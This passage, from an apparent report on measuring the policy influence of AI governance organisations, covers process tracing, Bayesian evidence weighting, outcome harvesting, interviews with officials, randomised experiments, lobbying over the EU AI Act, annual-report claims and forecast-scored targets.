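Process tracing has stricter rules for interpreting evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", which helps to tell one explanation from another. He sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient, both or neither. In the invented case, the hypothesis is that the committee took its definition from the group's paper.

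| Test | Evidence | If the reviewer finds it | If the reviewer finds the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | A member of the committee's staff came to the group's briefing | The hypothesis is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The paper existed before staff wrote the definition | The hypothesis survives | The paper was not the source |
| Smoking gun | The draft repeats a mistaken cross-reference from the paper | The paper was almost certainly the source | The hypothesis is somewhat less likely |
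| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting log names the paper as the only source of the definition | The paper was the source and the rivals were not | If the log names only another source, the paper was not the source |

A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is ruled out. The group has to pass this test, but passing proves little, because the insurers' submission and hundreds of other documents also existed before the draft. The mistaken cross-reference would be a smoking gun. Finding it would almost settle the question, but its absence would not, because a careful drafter would have corrected the mistake. Doubly decisive evidence, such as a complete drafting log, would settle the question either way, but evaluators can rarely get it, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods. Few committees keep such a log, and those that do are unlikely to show it to a campaign group.

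Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, since the same evidence can fall into different ones depending on what the reviewer already knows. The appearance of "a safeguard fails" in the draft is close to a smoking gun if nobody had used the phrase before the group did, but only a straw in the wind if lawyers had written it in a dozen earlier contracts. The group should therefore search older documents for the phrase before making any claim about it.

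Sherry Zaks, whose work Collier endorses in a 2019 addendum, pointed out that rival explanations can also be true together. The insurers may have convinced the staff that near misses matter, and the staff may then have looked for good wording and found it in the paper. In that case, evidence of the insurers' influence would not weaken the group's claim to have supplied the wording.

Process tracing tends to miss influence that left no record, as Dür found in European lobbying. It can also overstate a group's influence if the group chooses which evidence to test. Anyone who searches a hundred pages of draft law for matches with a long paper will find a few by chance. The group can guard against this by listing beforehand which passages it expects the committee to adopt, then reporting how many appeared.

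### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four tests sort evidence into rough categories, but real evidence can be anything from useless to conclusive. Collier's addendum recommends newer work that uses Bayes' rule to handle these degrees of strength. A reviewer starts with a probability that the hypothesis is true, then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

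Suppose a reviewer starts with a 30 per cent chance that the group was the source, because several organisations sent definitions and the staff could have written their own. The reviewer then learns that the paper predates the draft. If the group was the source, this had to be so, and its likelihood is 1.0. If the group was not the source, the paper might still have come out first, and the reviewer puts that likelihood at 0.7. The new probability is

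(0.3 × 1.0) / (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.79 ≈ 38 per cent.

The reviewer next finds that the distinctive wording matches. Staff often rewrite what they borrow, so the likelihood of a match is 0.6 if the group was the source. The reviewer puts it at 0.1 if the group was not. This gives

(0.38 × 0.6) / (0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.1) ≈ 79 per cent.

The match in wording is six times as likely if the group was the source, while the date is only about 1.4 times as likely. Together they multiply the odds by about 8.6. A sceptic who initially put the probability that the group was the source at 10 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent, and an admirer who started at 50 per cent would raise it to 90. A reviewer should therefore publish the likelihoods as well as the final probability, so that readers can start from their own estimates.

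Multiplying in this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, both if the group was the source and if it was not. In particular, if the group was not the source, the paper's earlier date must not make a match in wording more likely. The assumption would fail if the group and the committee's staff had both copied from an earlier source, such as a glossary that a standards body published two years ago.

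Imagine 1,000 cases in which the group was not the source. In 100 of them, the group and the staff both copied the glossary. The paper came out before the draft in all 100, and the wording matched in 91. In the other 900, the paper came out first in 600. The wording matched by chance in 1 per cent of cases, whichever came first, so it matched in 6 of those 600 and in 3 of the remaining 300. Overall, the paper came first in 700 of the 1,000 cases and the wording matched in 100, as the reviewer assumed. But among the 700 cases in which the paper came first, the wording matched in 97 (91 + 6), which is 14 per cent instead of 10. The final probability should then be 73 per cent, not 79.

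The error grows as the reviewer adds similar evidence. If the draft also repeats two of the paper's examples, and the reviewer gives this the same likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1, the probability rises from 79 to 96 per cent. But anyone who copied the definition from the glossary might well have copied its examples too, so the second match may add almost nothing to the first. If the reviewer finds the glossary and decides that staff were as likely to use that wording with or without the paper, the match is no longer evidence of the group's influence, and the probability falls back to 38 per cent.

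A reviewer can also use Bayes' rule when a search finds nothing. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket, where finding nothing is strong evidence that the pocket is empty. Suppose the reviewer searches the public record for an email in which staff discuss using the paper's definition. The chance of finding one is 20 per cent if the group was the source and 5 per cent if it was not. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the group was the source only from 79 to 76 per cent. If the committee opened its whole inbox, and the first chance rose to 90 per cent while the second stayed at 5 per cent, finding nothing would lower the probability to 28 per cent.

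These figures look more exact than they are, and a group that wants credit can choose flattering ones. The group would do better to ask an outsider to write down the likelihoods before seeing the evidence. Even an estimate of 79 per cent made in good faith refers only to where the words came from, not to what the committee would have written otherwise.

### Outcome harvesting

Contribution analysis begins with an organisation's plan, so it can miss unplanned influence. Outcome harvesting instead begins with changes that have already happened. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), which covers AI in public services, describes the method as collecting evidence of change and then working backwards to assess what contributed.

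For the invented group, an evaluator would list the changes in AI policy during the year that the group might have affected. These might include the committee's definition, a senator's speech about near misses, and a form on which the regulator now asks developers about failed safeguards. For each change, the evaluator would write down who did what and when, and what the group did beforehand. The evaluator would then ask somebody outside the group, such as the official who designed the form, whether the account is right. The group had never thought about forms, so checking against its plan would not have led it to this one. If the official says that she designed the form after reading the paper, the group has found a way to influence policy that it could use again.

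Outcome harvesting suits advocacy well, because campaigners often drop their plans when a minister resigns or a scandal breaks. Its weakness is that it lists only changes, so it omits attempts that changed nothing. If a group tried to influence 30 decisions and three of them changed, the harvest will describe those three and leave out the other 27. Staff also tend to nominate the changes they are proud of. They may not mention that an official who disliked the group's campaign removed a useful clause from another bill.

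An evaluator can take a list of changes from a source the group does not control, such as the full record of amendments to a draft law, and compare it with the group's own log of what it tried to change. The evaluator can then see how often the group tried and failed, and how often the law changed as the group wanted without the group trying to change it.

### Confidential interviews with officials

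For many decisions, only the officials who used an idea know where it came from. An aide is unlikely to say on the record that a campaign group wrote her boss's clause, so an interviewer usually has to promise not to name her.

Officials are franker when promised confidentiality, but not necessarily accurate. If a researcher from the group asks whether the paper was useful, the aide will probably say yes, because disagreeing would be awkward and she may want the group's help next year. People also remember a lively meeting better than a document they skimmed, and an official who has defended an idea for two years may sincerely believe that she thought of it. Because polite answers overstate the group's influence and an official's belief that the idea was hers understates it, the evaluator cannot simply discount every answer by the same amount.

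Somebody from outside the group should conduct the interviews soon, before officials have told the story many times. The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as "How did the committee arrive at this definition?", without mentioning the group. If an aide brings up the group's paper unprompted, that is much better evidence than if she agrees, when asked, that it was useful. The interviewer can then ask what other documents the staff had, and whether anyone argued for a different definition. Emails and old drafts can jog or correct an official's memory. It also helps to interview officials the group never briefed. If they describe incidents in the same terms as the officials it did brief, those terms were probably already in circulation.

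Readers cannot check an anonymous interview, but the evaluator can still publish how the interviews went, for example "We approached nine members of staff, six replied, and two named the paper before we mentioned it." This identifies no one and tells readers much more than a favourable quotation from an unnamed official. The three who did not reply also matter, because officials who found the paper useless have little reason to spend half an hour discussing it.

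Some researchers avoid interviews for these reasons. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis at Lund University, used a computer to analyse texts from the public consultation on the EU's AI Act, so that conversations with the lobbyists would not affect the results. However, this method can compare only what people wrote down.

### When an experiment is possible

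An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers choose at random who receives the advice. If the groups with and without the advice are large enough, they should be alike on average, so a later difference in their behaviour is good evidence that the advice caused it.

According to the UK guidance on AI interventions, a feasible experiment needs a well-defined group of people, a well-defined outcome, a stable intervention and a large enough sample. Where excluding anyone would be wrong or impractical, the evaluator can randomise who goes first or who receives encouragement to take part.

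The experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) met these conditions in Brazil, where thousands of mayors can make the same decision separately. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in October and November 2016. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a session on raising local tax revenue and used the other 937 as a control group. In 45 minutes, a local presenter explained that studies had found that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, showed the mayors a sample letter and took questions. The mayors also received a printed summary.

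Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said yes. The researchers estimated that attending raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

That figure is the estimated effect on mayors who attended because they were invited. Most invited mayors stayed away, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points. The researchers in effect divided this by the difference in attendance between invited and uninvited mayors. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

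Mayors might have claimed to follow advice from Harvard and Columbia out of politeness, so the researchers also questioned officials in the tax departments, who had less reason to be polite. The estimate was almost the same. To identify people who were answering carelessly, the researchers asked whether the letters mentioned a 1988 constitutional reform, which a tax reminder would have no reason to mention. Excluding those who said yes made little difference to the results. The researchers also checked the use of electronic procurement, which the session should not have affected, and found no effect. An evaluator interviewing officials about an AI law could use the same kinds of checks.

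In a separate experiment with 764 officials, Hjort and his co-authors tested whether research changes what politicians believe. They offered the officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes, and the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see them. About three quarters changed their estimates of how well such a programme would work. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but no more to studies from developing countries than to those from the United States.

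Both results are encouraging for groups that brief officials, but they are hard to apply to a national AI law. A Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters without asking a legislature, and the letters are cheap and annoy few people. An AI law needs a legislative majority and may impose costs on companies that can afford to fight it. The presenter in Brazil could also cite several randomised trials of the policy she recommended, while nobody has run such a trial of incident reporting by AI developers. Hjort and colleagues caution that mayors might respond differently to research from a local think tank than to a session that a trusted organisation and well-known universities had arranged.

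A single law also leaves nothing to randomise, and even the 50 American states would be too few for a study like the Brazilian one. The main estimate there used answers from 1,465 municipalities. With 50 states and the same attendance, the standard error would grow to about

5.3 × √(1,465 / 50) ≈ 29 percentage points,

so a true effect of 10 points would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

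An AI governance organisation can still run experiments on its own methods. The hypothetical group could choose 60 of 120 legislative offices at random to brief in the spring, and brief the rest in the autumn. In the summer, someone else could test whether staff in each office can explain how incident reporting works. If 20 per cent of the unbriefed offices could do so, the group would have a more than 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 45 per cent among the briefed offices. The experiment would underestimate the effect if briefed staff passed on what they learned to colleagues in unbriefed offices. The results could help the group decide whether briefings are worth giving, but they would not show who wrote the committee's definition.

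### Who shaped existing AI rules

Researchers and journalists have used some of these methods on AI rules, mostly to trace the influence of companies. The most contested case is the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed strict duties for developers of general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind ChatGPT, but by December negotiators had agreed on much weaker ones.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses process tracing to explain the change. Wang reconstructed the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023 using drafts, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports, and compared the sequence of events with what different explanations would predict. In this account, legislators resisted heavy lobbying by American companies such as Google and Microsoft,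 and gave way only after smaller European developers, notably Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had won over their own governments. Wang attributes the European firms' influence to their access to national governments, the credibility of their technical information and their fit with Europe's wish for technological independence.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) also found that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were important, but concluded that they and the large technology companies had together captured the process. The two accounts disagree about whether the American companies' lobbying worked. The order of events is only a hoop test, so it cannot settle this. The European firms became active before the rules got weaker, but the French and German governments also had their own reasons to want a domestic AI industry. A position paper from Mistral whose wording reappeared in a French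 government proposal would be better evidence.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) complicates Wang's account of the earlier period. It uses documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), several amendments that OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the text that the Parliament approved in June. Wang could still be right that legislators refused to give way on the central disputes, if those amendments concerned other provisions. The text was also the Parliament's negotiating position, so a match with it does not establish that OpenAI shaped the Act as adopted.

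Corporate Europe Observatory measured access in the same campaign by counting meetings about the Act in 2023. It found that members of the European Parliament held 66 per cent of theirs with corporate interests, and senior Commission officials 86 per cent. These figures are only slight evidence of influence. The group also obtained a document in which Meta proposed to EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes to the Act. Anyone tracing Meta's influence should count the proposals that failed as well as those that succeeded, since such a long list probably contained some changes that governments would have made anyway.

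Academic work on the Act has gone further in measuring groups' preferences than their influence. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used responses to the public consultation to compare the preferences of businesses, campaign groups and others, but left open how much they influenced the law. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) proposes using language software to compare lobbyists' position papers with members' speeches and amendments. The software can search far more text than a person could read, and may find links that do not appear in any register of meetings. But similar wording does not show who copied whom, and the software cannot rule out that both texts drew on a source outside its collection.

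US federal agencies publish proposed rules, invite comments and often discuss those comments in the final rule, where a group may find itself named. Being named does not show that the group changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, partly to protect themselves in court. An organisation can report a citation as a limited kind of outcome, but to show that it influenced the rule, it still has to identify the text that changed.

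Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that AI governance organisations supply officials with evidence that companies leave out. However, the study did not measure what the agencies did with this evidence.

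In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the guidance on AI in schools from 35 American states and Puerto Rico and traced 5,351 references in it to 328 sources. They found that 78 per cent of the documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit that publishes model guidance, and that some states had reproduced its text almost word for word. They also distinguished states that only list another state's guidance as a resource from those that acknowledge taking something from it, as Wisconsin does with material "borrowed from" Washington.

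Near-verbatim text in a document that credits TeachAI is about the strongest evidence of influence that public records can provide. TeachAI also made the tracing easier by publishing wording that states could copy. But the states might have copied a different organisation's model if TeachAI had not published one. The guidance is also not binding and may reach few classrooms. In a 2026 survey that Memon and colleagues cite, only 18 per cent of educators said that their school's administrators had given them any formal guidance on AI.

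## Self-assessment through annual reports and scored targets

Tracing one clause to its source can take an evaluator weeks, and few organisations pay for it. Most people who want to know what an AI governance organisation has achieved read its annual report instead. Staff write these reports about their own work, partly to attract donors, so the reader has to separate what the organisation did from what changed because of it.

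### Four reports on 2025

The table sorts the main claims that GovAI, IAPS, LawAI and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) made about 2025. The claims by IST, a think tank that also works on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, come from its *2025 Annual Report*. The table lists activities, such as advising a company, separately from finished outputs.

| Organisation | Activities | Outputs | Outcomes |
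| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI | Advised AI companies on their safety frameworks | 28 papers and reports; 81 three-month fellowships | Former fellows took jobs in government, AI companies and think tanks |
| IAPS | Met policymakers in Washington | 8 major reports; more than 40 media features; 29 fellowships | The federal AI Action Plan reflects some of its recommendations; two bills use its research |
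| LawAI | Advised the European AI Office | More than 30 publications; three large events | Former scholars joined the European AI Office |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Convened AI companies and officials on security | A draft security standard with 43 controls; two crisis simulations | Anthropic launched a public tracker, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute is drawing on its frameworks |

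None of these claims concerns impact in the strict sense, which is reasonable after one year. But the word "impact" still appears. IAPS, for example, calls the use of its research in the two bills "real legislative impact".

Claims about outputs are the easiest to check, but they still need definitions. GovAI's director puts the number of fellows at 74, while the chapter on training puts it at 81. Several headline figures measure how popular an organisation is with job-seekers. Applications to LawAI's research fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year, and GovAI's nearly doubled to 18,000. Growing interest in AI careers probably explains part of both increases, and many people may have applied to both organisations. LawAI's summary also gives an average score of 9.6 for how likely fellows were to recommend the programme, but only for the EU track, one of three.

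The outcomes matter more, but the wording used for them doesn't show that the organisation caused them. IAPS reports that its recommendations are "reflected" in the AI Action Plan's provisions on verifying where chips are and on research priorities. COMMUNIA, a European association that campaigns on copyright, likewise says its advocacy is "reflected" in the final Code of Practice. The word means that a policy ended up close to what the organisation wanted, which, as with Dür's preference attainment, could happen by luck or because many others wanted the same thing.

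IST makes more specific claims. It reports that its work inspired Anthropic to launch the tracker. This claim names an actor and a product, so a funder could check it with one email to Anthropic. IST's claim about school cybersecurity is weaker. IST says it published articles, sent a memo to policymakers and submitted comments in September 2025, after which Congress began considering whether a federal fund for school broadband should also cover cybersecurity. IST concludes that "the result speaks for itself", but by its own account, Congress had already signalled that it would reform the fund, and schools had asked for far more than a $200 million pilot scheme could give them, so Congress might well have considered the change without IST.

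GovAI and IAPS describe no failures in 2025, and no organisation gives a counterfactual estimate for any outcome in the table. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, comes closest to admitting failure. He recalls a July exercise in which officials and AI company staff each looked to the other side to take charge, and the organisers wondered whether they had "blown our chance". In the next few sentences, he reports that a participant from an AI company told him the event had profoundly influenced the company's research. Readers would learn more from knowing what the company now does differently.

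Some of the reports contain targets, mostly for growth. GovAI aims to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent in 2026, host around 100 fellows and support 18 to 20 year-long scholars. LawAI expects its staff to grow by half. Readers can check whether the organisations reach these figures, but both could do so without changing any policy.

Adding outcomes would not be hard. In 2025 a GovAI researcher proposed ways for the US Department of Labor to measure AI's effect on workers. GovAI could, for example, forecast a 30 per cent chance that the department will adopt one of them by the end of 2027. Its staff have already made similar forecasts, estimating how many AI models will pass various thresholds of computing power by 2028 and how much AI might raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

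### A young funder and an old parliamentary group

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, is more open about what it cannot yet show. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, explains that many of its grants are for unfinished projects and that its work typically takes years to have an effect. The report therefore focuses on the foundation's activities and why they are expected to be useful. Tilli says the foundation argued in the consultation on the EU's Code of Practice for including risks from many AI systems interacting, but does not claim that this influenced the drafters.

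This explanation is more honest than presenting activities as impact, but an organisation can give it every year. Tilli also sees "many early indications" that the work is promising, but the examples are fairly weak. For instance, 74 per cent of those who attended a summer school said it made them more motivated to work in the field, but people who choose to attend such a course are likely to be keen already. A young funder could commit itself further by stating what results its first grants should produce, and by what year.

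The best example of an organisation revisiting its earlier claims comes from just outside AI governance. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is a group of British MPs and peers who want Parliament to take more account of the long term, including the risk of catastrophes. Such groups have no formal powers, and charities or companies often pay for their staff, known as the secretariat. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) reviews 13 months in which the secretariat cost £63,500 and had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff.

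The secretariat set itself more than two dozen targets and aimed to meet 80 per cent of them. It met 59 per cent and published the whole list. It wanted 2,000 Twitter followers and got 829, and it wanted a tenth of all MPs and peers as members and got 7.5 per cent. But it gave filing the accounts the same weight as changing government policy. Without the four administrative targets, all of which it met, its success rate falls to about half. The targets also overlapped. Four of the missed ones were to publish an inquiry into long-term policymaking, get press coverage for it, discuss it with the Cabinet Office and see the government adopt its ideas, and all four depended on the staff finishing the inquiry.

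For each policy success, Brian and Hilton rated the importance of the change and gave two percentages. *Attribution* was the group's share of the useful work outsiders did to bring about the change, so the shares of all the organisations involved add up to 100 per cent. The *counterfactual* figure was the chance that the change would not have happened without the group.

As he was leaving the project in December 2025, Sam Hilton checked what had become of each success and revised these scores. He wrote the review, *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, as weeatquince (2025).

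| Policy | Score | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK government promise to review how it assesses risks | Importance | High | Medium |
| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish government's plans for a Future Generations Commissioner | Importance | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the 2025 scores for the British promise also cover a House of Lords committee on risk, which the group had helped bring about in 2020. Hilton found that the government had made its public register of national risks more detailed and now looked at some risks over five years instead of two. It had done little to make anyone accountable for managing them, and had not visibly changed its spending rules. Scotland still had no commissioner, and he thought a bill to create one was unlikely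 to pass before the 2026 election.

He reduced the attribution figures because other organisations had done much of the later work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had pressed the government to carry out recommendations on risk, and several groups had kept up the pressure in Scotland. In 2021 the group was therefore claiming a share of the credit for a promise, and in 2025 for what the government had done about it. Both are worth knowing, and an organisation should say which it is reporting.

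The counterfactual figures are more doubtful than Hilton allows. In 2021 he and Brian reasoned well about the British promise. Before writing their paper on risk, they would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10 per cent. They raised it to about a third because the government agreed so easily, which suggested that officials were already planning one. The same reasoning should have led to a lower Scottish figure by 2025. Organisations willing to campaign for four years after the group moved on might have started the campaign themselves, so 95 per cent looks too high.

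Hilton was proud of the work overall but had several regrets. He thought the group might have achieved more if it had focused more on asking for specific policies on specific risks and less on improving how government works in general. He wondered whether he should have carried on, perhaps unpaid, when funding ran short in 2021. He also felt he should have warned funders more clearly that the group's topics would change with its staff. The work moved towards defence and Ukraine after a colleague took over, and some donors may have paid for work they had not meant to support. The inquiry that had caused the group to miss four targets never came out. When the colleague who had taken over had a family emergency in 2024, nobody could replace her, and the group lost its registration for well over a year.

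The early reports showed none of this, and donors had acted on their results. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, once recommended the group because an evaluation had found a "concrete preliminary impact" on policy. A report's conclusion can also depend on when it is written. Introducing the group's first report, weeatquince (2020), in *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, complained that the group went from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact" just as he finished writing, because Parliament had approved the new committee.

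Hilton recommends that policy organisations do this kind of review five and ten years after a success. He relied mostly on public documents and admits that he can't see much of what the government does about risk. But the review still led him to rate both successes as less important, and one like it probably takes only days. An AI governance organisation that claims credit for a clause in 2026 could schedule a review for 2031.

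### Agreeing targets before the grant

The parliamentary group chose its targets in advance but did not say how likely it was to meet them. The adviser to large donors who considers it routine to monitor policy work would add a probability for each target. In his method, the donor and the grantee agree in writing on a handful of outcomes before the donor pays any money, and the grantee estimates the probability of each. They score all the outcomes once a year, including the failures, and the donor uses the results when deciding what to fund next.

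With a written list, a grantee can't attempt ten things and report only the two that worked, and donors can't change their minds afterwards about what they were paying for. The probabilities show donors how much risk the grantee is taking and expose fundraisers who promise more than their colleagues expect to deliver.

His worked example is a plan that his firm agreed with an American climate advocacy group in 2025.

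| Target | Stated chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Protect a loan subsidy at the Department of Energy and defend the department's other funding | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on the emissions intensity of goods, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a carbon border adjustment, a charge on carbon-intensive imports, in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
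| Reform energy regulation through a new Energy Act, passed in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| The same reform, but passed in 2029 | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill on permits in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for one in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

Excluding the conditional last row, the plan contains 11 forecasts whose probabilities add up to 3.4. If all of them came up for a decision, the group would expect to succeed at three or four and fail at the rest. A donor who reads the forecasts beforehand will not be alarmed by seven failures, and might be suspicious if there were none.

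The plan is much clearer than anything in the four annual reports, but it has faults that an AI governance organisation could avoid. The first target covers both the subsidy and other funding, so nobody can score it if only the subsidy survives. The separate figures for the House and the Senate do not give the chance that both pass a bill, which for the PROVE IT Act could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Almost any meeting could count as laying groundwork, so that target would be better if it named the sponsor, the committee and the month by which a bill should exist.

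The grantee that boasted of 20 policy recommendations saw even partial action on only four. Whether that was a bad result depends on what it had expected. If it had given each recommendation a 30 per cent chance of success, it would have expected six successes, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 24 per cent, assuming that the recommendations succeed or fail independently. If it had given each a 60 per cent chance, it would have expected 12, and the chance of four or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. Without forecasts, a donor cannot tell an ambitious grantee having an ordinary year from one that misunderstands its own work.

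### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the invented research group that wants AI developers to report serious incidents agrees three targets with a funder. The group estimates a 25 per cent chance that the legislature will enact its clause within a year, a 60 per cent chance that a committee will put the clause in a draft, and an 85 per cent chance that at least five legislative offices will ask for further advice. At the end of the year, six offices have asked for advice and the committee's draft includes the clause, but the legislature has not enacted the clause.

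The *Brier score*, which a meteorologist devised for weather forecasts, summarises how close such forecasts were. Each result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the results:

((0.25 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.85 − 1)²) / 3 = (0.0625 + 0.16 + 0.0225) / 3 ≈ 0.08.

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would always score 0.25.

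The score rewards honesty about any given target. If the group really believes that the committee has a 60 per cent chance of adopting the clause and says so, its expected score for that target is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

If a group has a 60 per cent chance of meeting a target and says so, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it says 90 per cent to impress the funder, the expected score worsens to 0.33. However, groups are not rewarded for choosing worthwhile targets. An honest forecast of 95 per cent has an expected score of about 0.05, so a group can get an excellent score by promising only to publish reports that it has nearly finished. A funder should not rank grantees by their Brier scores unless they forecast the same events.

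A score of 0.08 on three targets is also very weak evidence of *calibration*, meaning whether events the group gives a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time. Even if all three forecasts were exactly right, the group should expect to score about 0.19. It did better because each event went the more likely way, which gives the lowest score possible with those forecasts. If the group was badly overconfident, and the true chances were 10, 40 and 60 per cent, the probability of the same results would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 22 per cent. If the forecasts were right, it would be 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 38 per cent, which is less than twice as high.

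Testing calibration properly takes far more targets. Suppose a group gives every target an 80 per cent chance but meets only 60 per cent of them in the long run. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of targets the funder needs is roughly

(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 36.

With six targets a year, that would take six years. The calculation also assumes that the targets are independent. The parliamentary group's targets were not, because one late inquiry caused four misses.

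A funder can find out sooner whether its grantees as a whole are overconfident by pooling their forecasts. Twelve groups with three targets each would supply 36 forecasts in a year, though the pooled results would not show which groups are overconfident. One election might also cause a dozen targets to be missed together. For a single group, the useful part is discussing each missed target. If the clause failed because the chair of another committee blocked it, the group can find out whether it should have expected that.

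### A hit is not a contribution

A correct forecast shows that an organisation understood what was likely to happen, but not that it caused the outcome. A well-informed journalist could have forecast the fate of the geothermal tax credits as accurately as the climate group, without lobbying anyone. Others were also working on the group's targets. Founders Pledge advises donors and runs its own climate fund, and its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* lists a grant focused on the same loans office at the Department of Energy. If the subsidy survives, two sets of donors could each count that as a success.

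One remedy is to ask for a second probability. The research group could state that the committee has a 60 per cent chance of adopting the clause with the group's work and a 45 per cent chance without it. The group's expected contribution is 15 per cent of the clause's value. If the committee adopts the clause, there is a 25 per cent chance (0.15 / 0.60) that it would have rejected the clause without the group's work, which is a much more modest claim than "target met". This assumes the work never causes the committee to reject a clause it would otherwise have adopted.

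Nobody can score the second probability, because nobody can observe what the committee would have decided without the group. A funder could roughly check such estimates by asking all applicants for both probabilities and tracking whether the policies sought by those it rejects come about. If they do so more often than the rejected applicants predicted they would without funding, the funder should suspect that its grantees also underestimate what would happen without them. The check is rough because some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, and rejected applicants may differ from grantees. An outside forecaster with no stake in the grant could also estimate the second probability before the work begins.

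### Half a day a year

The adviser estimates that all this takes a grantee about half a day a year, while a practitioner replied that it takes longer. The time depends on the indicators. Anyone can look up whether the House passed a bill, so a group could score the climate plan in minutes. A group that promises to count requests from senior officials has to log them throughout the year and decide who is senior. The adviser's estimate of ten minutes applies only when the indicators need no special data collection. He also says that most grantees want to explain the targets they missed, which he treats as optional. With so few targets, the explanations are often more informative than the score, so the funder should allow time for them.

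Very few funders would have to agree on the shared indicators that the adviser and the practitioner both favour. For example, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy both fund GovAI and the Institute for Security and Technology, so if these two funders agreed, each grantee would have one less round of negotiation. But if every funder judges a group by the same few numbers, it could lose all its income after one bad year. Funders could reduce this risk by sharing definitions, such as what counts as an unprompted request, while each decides how much the results matter. Shared definitions would also make it easier to pool forecasts.

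### Indicators for research and advocacy

A commenter on the adviser's method suggested indicators, brainstormed with AI, for different kinds of AI governance organisation. The main ones for research and advocacy groups are a reasonable start, but each can be misleading.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Research** | | |
| A government document cites the group | An official knew of the work | Agencies also cite advice that they reject |
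| A legislature invites the group to give evidence | Somebody there finds it credible | Members may already have decided |
| Senior officials ask for advice unprompted | Officials expect the advice to be useful | They may only want support for an existing plan |
| A definition from a named paper appears in a draft law | Officials probably used the paper | Both may have copied an earlier source |
| **Advocacy** | | |
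| A bill contains text that the group drafted | A legislator found the text usable | Most bills never become law |
| Legislators sponsor a bill after meeting the group | The meetings may have persuaded them | The group may have chosen to meet likely supporters |
| New organisations join a coalition | Support is spreading | Signing a letter costs little |
| A clause survives amendment intact | The clause has lasting support | Perhaps nobody opposed it |

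Among the research indicators, unprompted requests are the most useful for routine monitoring. They are hard to fake and arrive within months, and a group can count them without naming anyone. GovAI reports that companies and governments made a growing number of requests for its expertise in 2025, but gives no figure. Readers would have learned more from a statement such as "41 requests, up from 23, of which 12 came from officials who had asked before". Repeat requests are especially good evidence, because officials seldom go back to someone whose advice was useless.

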